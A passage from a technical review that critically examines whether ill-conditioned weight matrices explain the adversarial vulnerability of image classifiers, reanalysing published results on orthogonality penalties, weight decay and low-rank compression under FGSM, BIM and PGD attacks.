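This result depends on holding the total variance fixed, however. Variances of 0.2 and 0.2 also have a condition number of 1, but they give an increase of 6, the largest of the three. The increase comes mainly from the smallest variance, where the model amplifies most, so the theorem fits the σ_max account better than it fits κ. The theorem also describes the data's covariance rather than a weight matrix, and its loss measures how well the model fits the data rather than how often it misclassifies.

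### Whether later layers compensate

The last row of the table adds a second layer, diag(0.1, 1), after diag(10, 1). Together they form the identity, and both points are again 0.707 from the boundary. The second layer also has κ = 10, so a penalty on κ would count both layers as faulty. (This is the rescaling counterexample in another form.)

The formula ‖x‖/(κε) compares only lengths, so it does not account for whether a later layer can still separate the inputs. An invertible but ill-conditioned layer turns the circle of inputs within an attacker's reach into a long, thin ellipse. Two circles that do not overlap become two ellipses that do not overlap, so a later layer can still separate them. Separation is permanently lost only when a layer maps some direction to zero.

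ReLU makes it harder for one layer to correct the conditioning of the layers before it. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a correction suited to one linear region may fail in another, because ReLU switches off different units for different inputs. For example, a layer with rows (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0, 1) has a condition number of 1.4. At the input (1, −0.5), the third unit outputs zero and the other two rows have a condition number of 10, so a next layer designed for all three units may not suit those two.

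They also measured singular values in two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the wider network, the largest singular value of the map from image to layer grew over the first five layers, while the small ones shrank considerably. ReLU had only a slight effect in the layers they checked. Later layers therefore did not even out the conditioning in this network, though these measurements don't show whether its score differences depended on the strongly amplified directions. In the narrower network, the condition number, defined using the pseudo-inverse, fell at the fifth layer, but only because the smallest singular values had disappeared, which means the network discarded more of the image.

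For ordinary adversarial examples, the condition number κ matters when the useful signal lies along directions with small singular values, the score difference also responds to directions with large ones, and later layers do not correct the imbalance. Knowing κ alone is not enough to tell whether these conditions hold.

### Changes that a network ignores

A small σ_min has a more direct effect, which is that the layer hardly notices some large changes. If v is the input direction that W stretches least, moving x a distance λ along it gives

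W(x + λv) = Wx + λ · σ_min · u

where u is a vector of length 1. Singh and colleagues used this to alter an MNIST zero, which their ordinary fully connected network had classified with a confidence of 0.999. They moved the image 20 units along the weakest direction, more than twice the length of a typical digit. The ordinary network's confidence that it was a zero stayed at 0.999, while that of the network trained with the orthogonality penalty was 0.105. Many of the altered pixels lay outside the valid range from 0 to 1. After the researchers clipped them, the figures were 0.916 and 0.454.

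Clipping closes about half of the gap, presumably because the clipped change no longer lies along the weakest direction. Both networks also seem to have received the same image. If so, the regularised network was tested on the ordinary network's weakest direction rather than its own. An orthogonality penalty also cannot remove the 528 or more directions that a network's first layer discards, and a digit could move 20 units, or any other distance, along any of them without affecting that network's output.

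Behrmann and colleagues used these ignored directions to turn an image of a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing any output of the network's first layer, which had 100 units.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, treat this as a second kind of adversarial example, called invariance-based, in which the correct answer changes but the network's answer does not, the reverse of the usual kind. The altered zero meets this definition only if a person would read it as something else, which Singh and colleagues did not test.

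Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, uses some of them as class scores, and does not use the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the network was about as accurate as a standard classifier. A gradient-based search gave similar results on a conventional network.

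Their explanation involves the training loss rather than ill-conditioning. The usual loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right class, but not for using the rest. They therefore proposed a new loss that discourages the network from leaving information about the class in the numbers it doesn't use to classify.

Later work suggests that a network can be blind in this way without being ill-conditioned. The confidence in one class is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row and a pseudo-inverse condition number of 1. Near any given image, the confidence changes along its gradient but hardly changes for small steps perpendicular to it. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, used these perpendicular directions to move a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. They removed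 the part of each step that lay along the gradient and added a small correction to keep the confidence up. The final picture looked like the terrier, but a standard ImageNet classifier still labelled it a goose with very high confidence. The method also worked on an adversarially trained classifier.

Reducing a network's sensitivity can make it more likely to keep its answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an MNIST network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the examples made by an algorithm and 12% of those made by hand. The proof guaranteed only that the network's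 answer would stay the same, so it remained valid even when the correct answer changed. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, likewise reports that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable to such invariance-based examples than undefended networks.

Raising σ_min can make a layer respond to some changes that it would otherwise nearly ignore, but FGSM and PGD do not test for this response.

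### Pixel-bounded attacks

Singh and colleagues also define κ with Euclidean lengths, but the attacks in their 2018 experiments limit the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ limit). For a flat boundary, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is the score difference divided by ‖w‖₂, where w is the gradient of the score difference and ‖w‖₂ is its Euclidean length. The smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary is the score difference divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the corresponding rule for curved functions: a small ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient.

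Singular values do not determine ‖w‖₁. Suppose two units each take a 784-pixel image as input. The first gives a weight of 1 to one pixel and 0 to the rest, while the second gives every pixel a weight of 1/28. Each unit's weights form a one-row matrix whose only singular value is ‖w‖₂ = 1. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 for the first unit and 28 for the second, so at the same score difference, an attacker can fool the second by changing each pixel only 1/28 as much.

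One could instead define κ using each vector's largest absolute entry rather than its Euclidean length. Orthogonal matrices would then not always have the ideal condition number of 1. For example, a 784×784 orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/28 or −1/28 has a condition number of 1 under the Euclidean definition but 784 under the new one.

The signal-to-noise argument has the same problem. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two classification tasks with d inputs and the same Euclidean signal-to-noise ratio. Each task has two Gaussian classes with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 12 apart in Euclidean distance. The attacker may change each input by up to 6/√d. If the difference between the centres is spread evenly over all the inputs, the attacker can cancel it, and no classifier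 does better than guessing. If the difference lies in a single input, the best classifier's error rate under attack falls below one in a hundred million when d is large.

The margin guarantee also holds for pixel-bounded attacks if the Lipschitz constant K is measured in the attack's own norm. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the factor √2 then becomes 2, so the margin must exceed 2Kε. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), which constructs networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, gives the requirement as Kε/2, which is too lenient by a factor of four. For a classifier with a single input x and scores x and −x, K is 1 and the margin at x = 0.5 is 1, so the Kε/2 condition would guarantee safety against any change smaller than 2, but a change of −0.6 reverses the decision.

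Vulnerability also depends on the number of pixels, which κ does not measure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, under standard random initialisation, a network's vulnerability to a fixed change per pixel grows with the square root of the input dimension. To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, while the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew roughly as predicted. Strong enough adversarial training removed this growth.

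Their results also suggest that the mismatch may matter less in practice than in principle. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional, so reducing one also reduced the other. Their ratio depended on the number of pixels. Euclidean measurements may therefore be reasonable for comparing networks on images of one size, such as the 28×28 images in the 2018 experiments, but not across image sizes.

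## Experiments that push weights towards orthogonality

Singh and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly in 2018 by training the same networks with and without a penalty that makes their weight matrices better conditioned, then attacking both versions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the penalised networks resisted most of the attacks better. But the penalty changes more than κ, so the improvement may not be due to better conditioning.

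### What the penalty acts on

For each layer, they added this term to the training loss:

L_cond = λ(WᵀW − I)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty's strength. An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I and so incurs no penalty. As printed, the formula gives a matrix, but a loss has to be a single number. Presumably they summed the squares of the entries, which is the version that Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, call soft orthogonality. For a matrix with n columns and at least as many rows, that sum depends only on the singular values:

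‖WᵀW − I‖²_F = (σ₁² − 1)² + … + (σ_n² − 1)²

A singular value of 3 adds 64 to this sum, while a singular value of 0.1 adds about 0.98 and a zero adds only 1. Shrinking large singular values therefore reduces the penalty much more than raising small ones, so an orthogonality penalty is largely a penalty on σ_max. When κ falls under such a penalty, κ alone doesn't show whether σ_max fell or σ_min rose.

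There is a further ambiguity. Singh and colleagues apply the penalty to the "l2-normalized" weight matrix without explaining the normalisation. If they scaled each column to length 1, the penalty removes overlap between columns but ignores their lengths. The matrix diag(10, 1) would then incur no penalty, although its κ is 10. (The penalty in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* avoids the problem by pushing WᵀW towards a multiple of the identity, which targets κ and leaves the overall scale free.)

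They chose λ separately for each layer, giving larger values to layers with larger condition numbers. They also monitored validation accuracy, because a large λ reduced it. They were right not to tune λ on the attacks, because tuning on the attacked test images could have produced a gain by selection alone.

### Results without adversarial training

Network A has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of size 5×5, followed by fully connected layers of 1,024 and 10 units. Network B is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the largest condition number of any layer in network A from 17.56 to 3.73 and left clean accuracy at 99.2%.

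| Attack on network A (MNIST) | ε | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 48.0% | 67.5% |
| FGSM | 0.2 | 19.0% | 38.5% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| BIM | 0.1 | 20.5% | 46.4% |
| BIM | 0.15 | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| FGSM, transferred | 0.3 | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The gain is large at intermediate values of ε and almost disappears at high ones. One would expect this pattern if the penalty moved the decision boundaries somewhat further from the inputs, since a strong enough attack still reaches nearly all of them.

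A useful summary is therefore the ε at which accuracy falls to 50%. Interpolating between the published FGSM results gives the following:

| Dataset and network | Largest κ, ordinary → penalised | Reduction in κ | ε at 50% accuracy | Increase in ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 17.56 → 3.73 | 4.7-fold | 0.147 → 0.180 | 23% |
| MNIST, B | 995.70 → 251.19 | 4.0-fold | 0.056 → 0.067 | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST, A | 15.94 → 5.63 | 2.8-fold | 0.050 → 0.060 | 19% |
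| Fashion-MNIST, B | 513.33 → 49.01 | 10.5-fold | 0.029 → 0.032 | 13% |

All four networks improved, so the gain is unlikely to be luck in one training run. But the improvement doesn't grow with the reduction in κ, and the network with the largest reduction improved the least. Four single runs on different networks and datasets can't settle whether κ is the main cause, but if it were, larger reductions would probably bring larger improvements.

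BIM was a much stronger attack than FGSM, leaving the ordinary network A with 20.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 79.1% under FGSM. Against BIM, the penalty raised the ε at which accuracy falls to 50% from roughly 0.077 to 0.096, or 24%. This is about the same proportional gain as against FGSM, so the benefit is not limited to one-step attacks. However, BIM ran for only six steps at ε = 0.1 and nine at ε = 0.15.

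For the black-box attack, Singh and colleagues trained a substitute network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They started from 150 test images and generated more, using network A's predictions as labels. They then made FGSM examples on the substitute and tested network A on them. The penalty raised accuracy at every ε they tried, for example from 35.1% to 43.2% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.3. The attack never used network A's gradients, so it could not have been weakened by misleading ones. These results are therefore modest evidence that the penalty did more than obstruct gradients.

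The description of the randomised attack contains an error. RAND+FGSM first moves each pixel by a random step of size α and then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α. Both versions of the paper give α as 0.5, but no ε in the experiment exceeds 0.3, so the second step would have a negative size and the attack would *lower* the loss. The results fit α = 0.05 instead. At ε = 0.05, the ordinary network scored 99.1%, almost its clean accuracy, as expected if the gradient step had size zero. At larger values of ε, the accuracy is close to that under plain FGSM at ε − 0.05. With α = 0.05, this attack is a slightly weaker FGSM, so it adds little independent evidence.

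Singh and colleagues also describe the white-box attacker as someone who knows the architecture and training data and can train the model from them, whereas the usual definition gives the attacker the actual weights. If they attacked a retrained copy, their white-box figures measure transfer between two networks and overstate robustness.

### Condition numbers before training

The hypothesis concerns *learned* weight matrices, but the study does not report κ at the start of training. This is a serious gap for network B. A square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers is usually ill-conditioned. For a 256×256 matrix, a standard formula from random matrix theory gives a median κ of about 940, and half of all such matrices have a κ between roughly 540 and 2,000. Network B has only one 256×256 layer, and its largest κ after ordinary training on MNIST was 996.

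The first convolutional layer of network A gives a 25×32 matrix, which is nearly square, and a random matrix of that shape typically has a condition number (κ) somewhat above 10. The network's other layers are far from square, and random matrices of their shapes have κ below 4. Network A's largest κ was 17.56 on MNIST and 15.94 on Fashion-MNIST.

So training may have contributed little to these condition numbers. They look much like what the layers' shapes would produce by themselves, which would also explain why network B's κ is more than 50 times network A's. The ordinary networks are therefore weak evidence that learning produces ill-conditioned weights. A large κ could still be harmful, since even a random layer could pass a signal on badly.

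### Adversarial training raised κ

Singh and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3, with and without the penalty. For network A on MNIST, the results were:

| Training | Largest κ | FGSM accuracy, ε = 0.1 | FGSM accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.56 | 79.1% | 2.4% |
| Penalty | 3.73 | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial | 121.78 | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial and penalty | 23.49 | 96.6% | 97.9% |

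Adversarial training made the condition number κ about seven times larger, but it also raised FGSM accuracy at ε = 0.3 by 85 percentage points. High FGSM accuracy therefore did not require a low κ, and the other changes that adversarial training made to the network mattered far more. A high κ may still be harmful, since the same network might have done even better with a lower one.

The last two rows are relevant to that possibility. Adding the penalty to adversarial training cut κ from 121.78 to 23.49 and raised accuracy to 97.9%. This is the comparison most favourable to the hypothesis at large ε, although, as before, the penalty may have acted through σ_max. However, the two adversarially trained networks have the largest κ of the four, larger even than that of the ordinary network, which gets almost everything wrong at that ε.

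The 97.9% figure is doubtful. With both methods, accuracy rose with the size of the attack, from 96.6% at ε = 0.1 to 97.9% at ε = 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot increase with attack size, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 may also change it by only 0.1. FGSM at ε = 0.3 must therefore have missed adversarial examples within its limit.

A network trained on one-step attacks can learn to resist only those attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a large residual network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 classified 84.89% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% of images attacked with AutoAttack. Training at ε = 4/255 avoided this failure, and the network classified 61.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues do not name the attack they trained on, so we can't tell whether their networks failed in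 the same way. They ran BIM and the black-box attack only on networks trained without adversarial examples, so they tested the adversarially trained networks, which had the highest scores in the study, only against FGSM.

This weakness affects the evidence on both sides. If the adversarially trained network would fail under a longer attack, it is ill-conditioned and fragile, as the hypothesis predicts, and no longer a clear example of a robust network with a large κ.

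Network B's results raise similar doubts. Although the researchers trained it at ε = 0.3, it scored only 6.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.15. Its scores do, however, fall steadily as ε grows. At ε = 0.1, the adversarially trained version was 33.6% accurate with a κ of 1,192, while the version with only the penalty was 16.0% accurate with a κ of 251. Adding the penalty to adversarial training reduced κ eightyfold, to 14.9, and raised accuracy to 44.5%. The ε at which accuracy fell to 50% increased by 11%, less than in any of the four comparisons without adversarial training.

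### Weight decay as a control

The study does not report the spectral norms or margins of its networks, so it is unclear whether the penalised networks resisted attacks because σ_min rose, because σ_max fell, or because the margins grew relative to the network's sensitivity. It also does not report repeated runs, so a difference like 2.4% against 2.8% could be due to chance. Finally, it does not include a comparison with weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights that shrinks large singular values without aiming at orthogonality. If weight decay produced the same gain, there would be little reason to attribute that gain to a lower κ.

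*Parseval Networks*, published a year earlier, had included such a comparison. Its method adds a small correction after every training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The Parseval correction replaces each singular value σ with σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers those above 1. The researchers trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units in three ways and plotted the singular values of the CIFAR-10 networks. Plain training gave a wide spread, with nearly as many small values as large ones. Weight decay left only a few sizeable values, especially in the later layers, while the Parseval correction put nearly all of them close to 1. Under FGSM attacks, the Parseval networks consistently performed better than those with weight decay on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

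This is better evidence that the whole spectrum has an effect than anything in the 2018 study, but it doesn't isolate κ because the networks did not have matched spectral norms. The researchers attributed the result to the Lipschitz constant, and their attack was again FGSM.

They also trained large residual networks, in which some layers add their input to their output. The full method replaces each such sum with a weighted average, which keeps the Lipschitz constant from growing but doesn't constrain the conditioning of any weight matrix. They tested the orthogonality correction with and without this change on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10. For a perturbation about 1% as long as the image, the ordinary network scored 44.6%, orthogonality alone 50.0%, and both changes together 55.4%. At about 2.2%, orthogonality alone did slightly worse than the ordinary network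 (33.0% against 34.5%), while both together reached 41.2%. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, where orthogonality alone scored 61.4% and the ordinary network 67.2%. The ordinary networks already had weight decay. The weighted averages thus added about as much as orthogonality did at the smaller perturbation size, and accounted for all of the gain at the larger one.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, ran the kind of retest that the orthogonality penalty needed. They trained a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with several standard methods and attacked each version at ε = 4/255, first with ordinary FGSM and PGD and then with versions corrected for failures of the gradient. For example, when very large scores make the gradient vanish, the corrected attack aims at the second most likely class.

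| Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Corrected FGSM | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Orthogonality penalty | 93.47% | 27.19% | 13.25% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34% | 31.50% | 9.86% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

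The orthogonality penalty makes networks more robust to FGSM than no regularisation does, much as it did in 2018. But plain weight decay does better than the penalty, and its lead grows when the attack improves. Neither method makes networks meaningfully robust to PGD, even at half the ε that RobustBench uses.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value but is not designed to raise the small ones. The network trained with it had 2.25% accuracy under the corrected PGD, compared with 0.01% for the network trained with the orthogonality penalty. This fits the view that σ_max matters more than κ, but 2.25% is still low, and clean accuracy was six points lower than with the orthogonality penalty. The results are stronger evidence that a network can gain several points under FGSM and still have almost no robustness under PGD.

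These results suggest that the gain seen in the MNIST experiments does not carry over to a larger network on harder images, and that any such experiment needs weight decay as a control. They do not directly overturn the MNIST results, because MNIST is an easier task and the gain there did appear under BIM, an attack related to PGD.

### Penalties in larger networks

Researchers have often used orthogonality penalties for reasons unrelated to attacks. Bansal and colleagues tested how four versions affected clean accuracy. The best one penalises the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, which measures the worst deviation from orthogonality instead of the total. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the error rate from 20.50% to 18.19%, while a penalty on σ_max alone reduced it only to 19.08%. Keeping the whole spectrum near 1 can therefore help a network learn in a way that limiting σ_max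 does not. They did not report results under attack. They also reduced the penalty during training and switched it off after 120 epochs (passes through the training data), so its benefit may not depend on the final weights being orthogonal.

They raise an objection that would apply to network A. Its first layer has 25 rows and 32 columns, so WᵀW is a 32×32 matrix of rank at most 25 and can never equal the identity. They call the penalty biased for such matrices and propose adding a second term, ‖WWᵀ − I‖²_F. But a lemma in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, implies that the two terms differ only by a constant, which is 7 for this layer and has no effect on training. Despite the objection, the squared penalty can still push all 25 nonzero singular values towards 1.

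The two-term version is therefore the original penalty at twice the strength. In one network on CIFAR-100, Bansal and colleagues measured error rates of 17.59% with the original and 19.78% with the two-term version. This gap can only come from the doubled strength, chance, or a difference in implementation, although they attributed it to the type of orthogonality each version enforces. A two-point gap from any of these causes is a good reason to repeat runs in attack experiments too.

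Wang and colleagues prove that orthogonal filters are necessary but not sufficient for the whole convolution to be orthogonal. Their penalty therefore also compares each filter with shifted copies of itself and of the other filters, wherever the patches overlap. In one layer of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, the singular values of the full convolution fell off rapidly after ordinary training and more slowly with orthogonal filters. With the new penalty, almost all stayed at 1.

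Wang and colleagues then attacked this network with a search method that uses only its outputs. The attack needed 46,000 queries to reach a 90% success rate, against 27,000 for an ordinary network. They emphasise that it took seven times as long, but running time measures the computation an attack needs, not how far inputs lie from a decision boundary. After the same number of iterations, the attack had reduced accuracy almost as far with the penalty (to 5.5%) as without it (to 3.5%). They did not attack a network with merely orthogonal filters, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from correcting the convolution's spectrum.

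Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, penalise the condition number κ directly. On MNIST, their penalty lowered κ substantially and made networks more resistant to random noise. It isolates the effect of κ better than an orthogonality penalty does, but resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to adversarial attacks.

Other researchers moved from penalties to layers that are orthogonal by construction. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) attributes this shift to practical constraints on regularisation. Kurtz, Bar and Giryes (2023) kept the soft penalty in *Group Orthogonalization Regularization For Vision Models Adaptation and Robustness* and tested it with AutoAttack. They divided each layer's filters into groups and penalised overlap only within each group, which requires less computation.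 They added this penalty to two adversarial training methods, TRADES and FAT, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a whole batch of images, the penalty made almost no difference. Networks trained with TRADES had 52.45% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty, and 52.33% or 53.14% with it, depending on its strength. Those trained with FAT had 43.62% accuracy without the penalty, and 43.39% or 43.71% with it.

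The gains were larger with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image. Robust accuracy rose from 49.72% to as much as 51.56% for TRADES, and from 34.19% to 45.04% for FAT. But the FAT network without the penalty also had poor clean accuracy, at 82.83%, compared with 88.17% with the penalty and 88.60% for the version with batch normalisation. The penalty brought both clean and robust accuracy up to about the level of the batch-normalised network, so it may mainly have fixed a training problem.

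A penalty within groups also does not control the layer's condition number. Two groups could contain nearly identical sets of filters, with the filters in each group orthogonal to one another. The penalty would be zero, but the matrix of all the filters would have a very large condition number.

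## Experiments with low-rank networks

A low-rank weight matrix sends some input directions to zero. Engineers train such matrices to save memory and computation, but the compression also changes the singular values. Low-rank networks are therefore a useful test of the 2018 hypothesis that ill-conditioning makes networks easy to fool. If the hypothesis is right, compression that worsens the conditioning should reduce robustness, and repairing the conditioning should restore it. Two groups report this pattern, but others find that low rank makes networks harder to fool.

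### The small core of a low-rank layer

Any n×m matrix W of rank r can be factorised as W = USVᵀ, where U is n×r, V is m×r, and S is an invertible r×r matrix. The columns of U are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, as are those of V. Storing the three factors takes r(n + m + r) numbers instead of nm. For a 512×512 layer, a 50% saving requires a rank of about 115, and an 80% saving requires a rank of about 49.

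Vᵀ reduces the input to r numbers, S stretches and mixes them, and U turns the result into an output vector. U preserves every length, and Vᵀ preserves the length of the part of the input it keeps. All the stretching therefore happens in S, whose singular values are the nonzero singular values of W. Researchers can track the conditioning of the whole layer by decomposing S, which takes much less computation than decomposing W. They track the pseudo-inverse condition number because the ordinary κ of a square low-rank matrix is always infinite.

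Keeping S well-conditioned also helps with training. Savostianova and colleagues' update rules for U and V contain the inverse of SSᵀ, so a tiny singular value of S can make the updates unstable. In one test, they started several low-rank methods from cores whose singular values decayed in powers of two. Their own method and one other still trained well, but the performance of the rest dropped sharply. A low-rank network with a well-conditioned core may therefore resist attacks better simply because it has learned the task better.

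### Clamping the singular values

Savostianova and colleagues found that the condition numbers of the layers in LeNet5, a small convolutional network, grew moderately during ordinary training on MNIST but exploded under three low-rank methods. They argue that the singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters. This explanation concerns the largest singular value, σ_max, at least as much as the condition number, κ.

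Their remedy, CondLR, adjusts S after every training step. It computes s, the root mean square of the singular values, and moves any value outside the band from s − h to s + h to the nearest edge. With h = τs/(2 + τ), this guarantees

κ ≤ (s + h) / (s − h) = 1 + τ

Suppose the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and τ = 0.1. Then s is about 1.73 and the band runs from 1.65 to 1.81. Clamping reduces the condition number κ from 3 to 1.1, but it also reduces the largest singular value, σ_max, by 40%. Since σ_max is never below s, clamping can lower it but never raise it. Comparing a clamped network with an unclamped one therefore does not isolate the effect of κ.

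The main experiment used VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack was FGSM at ε = 0.006, about a fifth of the limit that RobustBench uses. Cayley SGD and Projected SGD are uncompressed methods that keep every weight matrix orthogonal.

| Method | Compression | κ of each layer | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | unconstrained | 90.87% | 46.40% |
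| Cayley SGD | none | 1 | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Projected SGD | none | 1 | 85.84% | 41.24% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 1 | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | at most 1.1 | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | at most 1.5 | 89.99% | 48.77% |
| Three other low-rank methods | 50% | unconstrained | 83.67–89.95% | 32.33–38.56% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 1 | 90.54% | 42.37% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | at most 1.1 | 90.63% | 37.60% |
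| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | at most 1.5 | 88.84% | 37.87% |
| Three other low-rank methods | 80% | unconstrained | 84.38–88.45% | 28.83–32.34% |

Controlling the spectrum clearly helped here. At both compression levels, every clamped network in the table beats every unconstrained low-rank network. With 50% compression and τ = 0.1, CondLR also beats the uncompressed network by almost six points.

But among the clamped networks, a lower κ does not always mean more robustness. At 50% compression, the perfectly conditioned network does worse than the ordinary one, and loosening the limit on κ from 1 to 1.1 gains more than ten points. The method is motivated by the product of the layers' condition numbers. With 16 layers, loosening the limit lets that product rise from 1 to about 4.6, so the theory would predict less robustness, if anything. At 80% compression, however, τ = 0 is best. The tables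 give single figures without a spread, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The results on MNIST at ε = 0.06 follow a clearer pattern. The three CondLR versions with 50% compression scored highest, between 95.82% and 96.68%, followed by the ordinary network at 93.28% and the unconstrained low-rank methods at 89.66% to 92.45%.

Savostianova and colleagues also tried fixing s at 1 instead of computing it from the current singular values. Their tables presumably label this version "mean". If so, it has κ = 1, like the τ = 0 version, but it scored 34.59% at 50% compression on CIFAR-10, seven points lower than the τ = 0 version. The MNIST figures for this row are unusable because the main table gives 87.73% at ε = 0.06 and the supplementary table gives 96.14% for the same setting.

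### Orthogonal networks with different robustness

The two orthogonal methods allow a cleaner comparison because both keep every layer's singular values at 1, so their networks have the same κ and σ_max. They differ in how they make the weights orthogonal again after a training step. Cayley SGD approximates the Cayley transform, a formula that produces orthogonal matrices, while Projected SGD uses a standard matrix factorisation.

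On MNIST at ε = 0.06, the Cayley network scored 94.97% and the Projected network 62.60%. Neither the conditioning nor the spectral norms of the layers can explain this 32-point gap, because the two networks were equal in both.

Margins can probably explain the gap between the Cayley and Projected networks. The Projected network misclassified 3.4% of clean digits, compared with 1.3% for the Cayley network, so it had learned the task less well and presumably left more digits close to a boundary. Later CIFAR-10 figures fit this explanation. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* quotes results from another paper in which both methods reached about 89.7% clean accuracy. Under FGSM at ε = 0.006, the Cayley network then scored 45.29% and the Projected network 45.74%, so the four-point gap in the table above had disappeared.

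Perfect conditioning also failed to beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The Cayley network's layers all had κ = 1, but it scored 45.08% under attack, slightly less than the ordinary network's 46.40%.

### Penalising an uneven core

CondLR requires its user to choose each layer's rank in advance. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression* introduced RobustDLRT, which adjusts the ranks during training and replaces the clamp with a penalty:

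R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F

Here α² is the mean of the squared singular values of S. The penalty R is zero when all the singular values are equal, whatever their size. When they are unequal, R depends on their size as well as on κ, since doubling S quadruples R. Training can therefore reduce R by shrinking S without lowering κ.

The penalty also acts mostly on large singular values. It pushes each value σ towards α with a force proportional to σ(σ² − α²). For singular values of 10 and 1, α² is 50.5, and the penalty pushes the 10 down ten times as hard as it pushes the 1 up. A fall in κ is therefore likely to come with a fall in σ_max, as with the orthogonality penalty of 2018.

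The researchers prove that

κ(S) ≤ exp( R(S) / (√2 · σ_min²) )

For a core with two singular values, the right side equals exp((κ² − 1)/2). The bound is nearly exact at 1.11 when κ is 1.1, but it is about 3 × 10²¹ when κ is 10, so the guarantee is informative only for a core that is already close to well-conditioned.

At each step, RobustDLRT temporarily doubles the rank by adding directions from the gradient, trains the enlarged core with the penalty, and then discards the smallest singular values. This last step alone lowers the pseudo-inverse condition number. For example, discarding 0.1 from the singular values 10, 5 and 0.1 lowers it from 100 to 2, although the layer then maps one more input direction to zero.

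The paper uses one VGG16 layer to illustrate the problem. The data were UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes.

| Training | σ_max | σ_min | κ | Network accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 54.96% |
| Low-rank, no penalty | 2.78 | 0.82 | 3.38 | 43.39% |

The condition number κ rises by a factor of 1.72, because σ_max grows by a factor of 1.49 and σ_min shrinks by a factor of 1.15. On a logarithmic scale, σ_max accounts for about three quarters of the increase, so the example fits an explanation based on σ_max at least as well as one based on κ. The example covers only one layer, and the paper notes that the difference may be smaller in others.

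### RobustDLRT under several attacks

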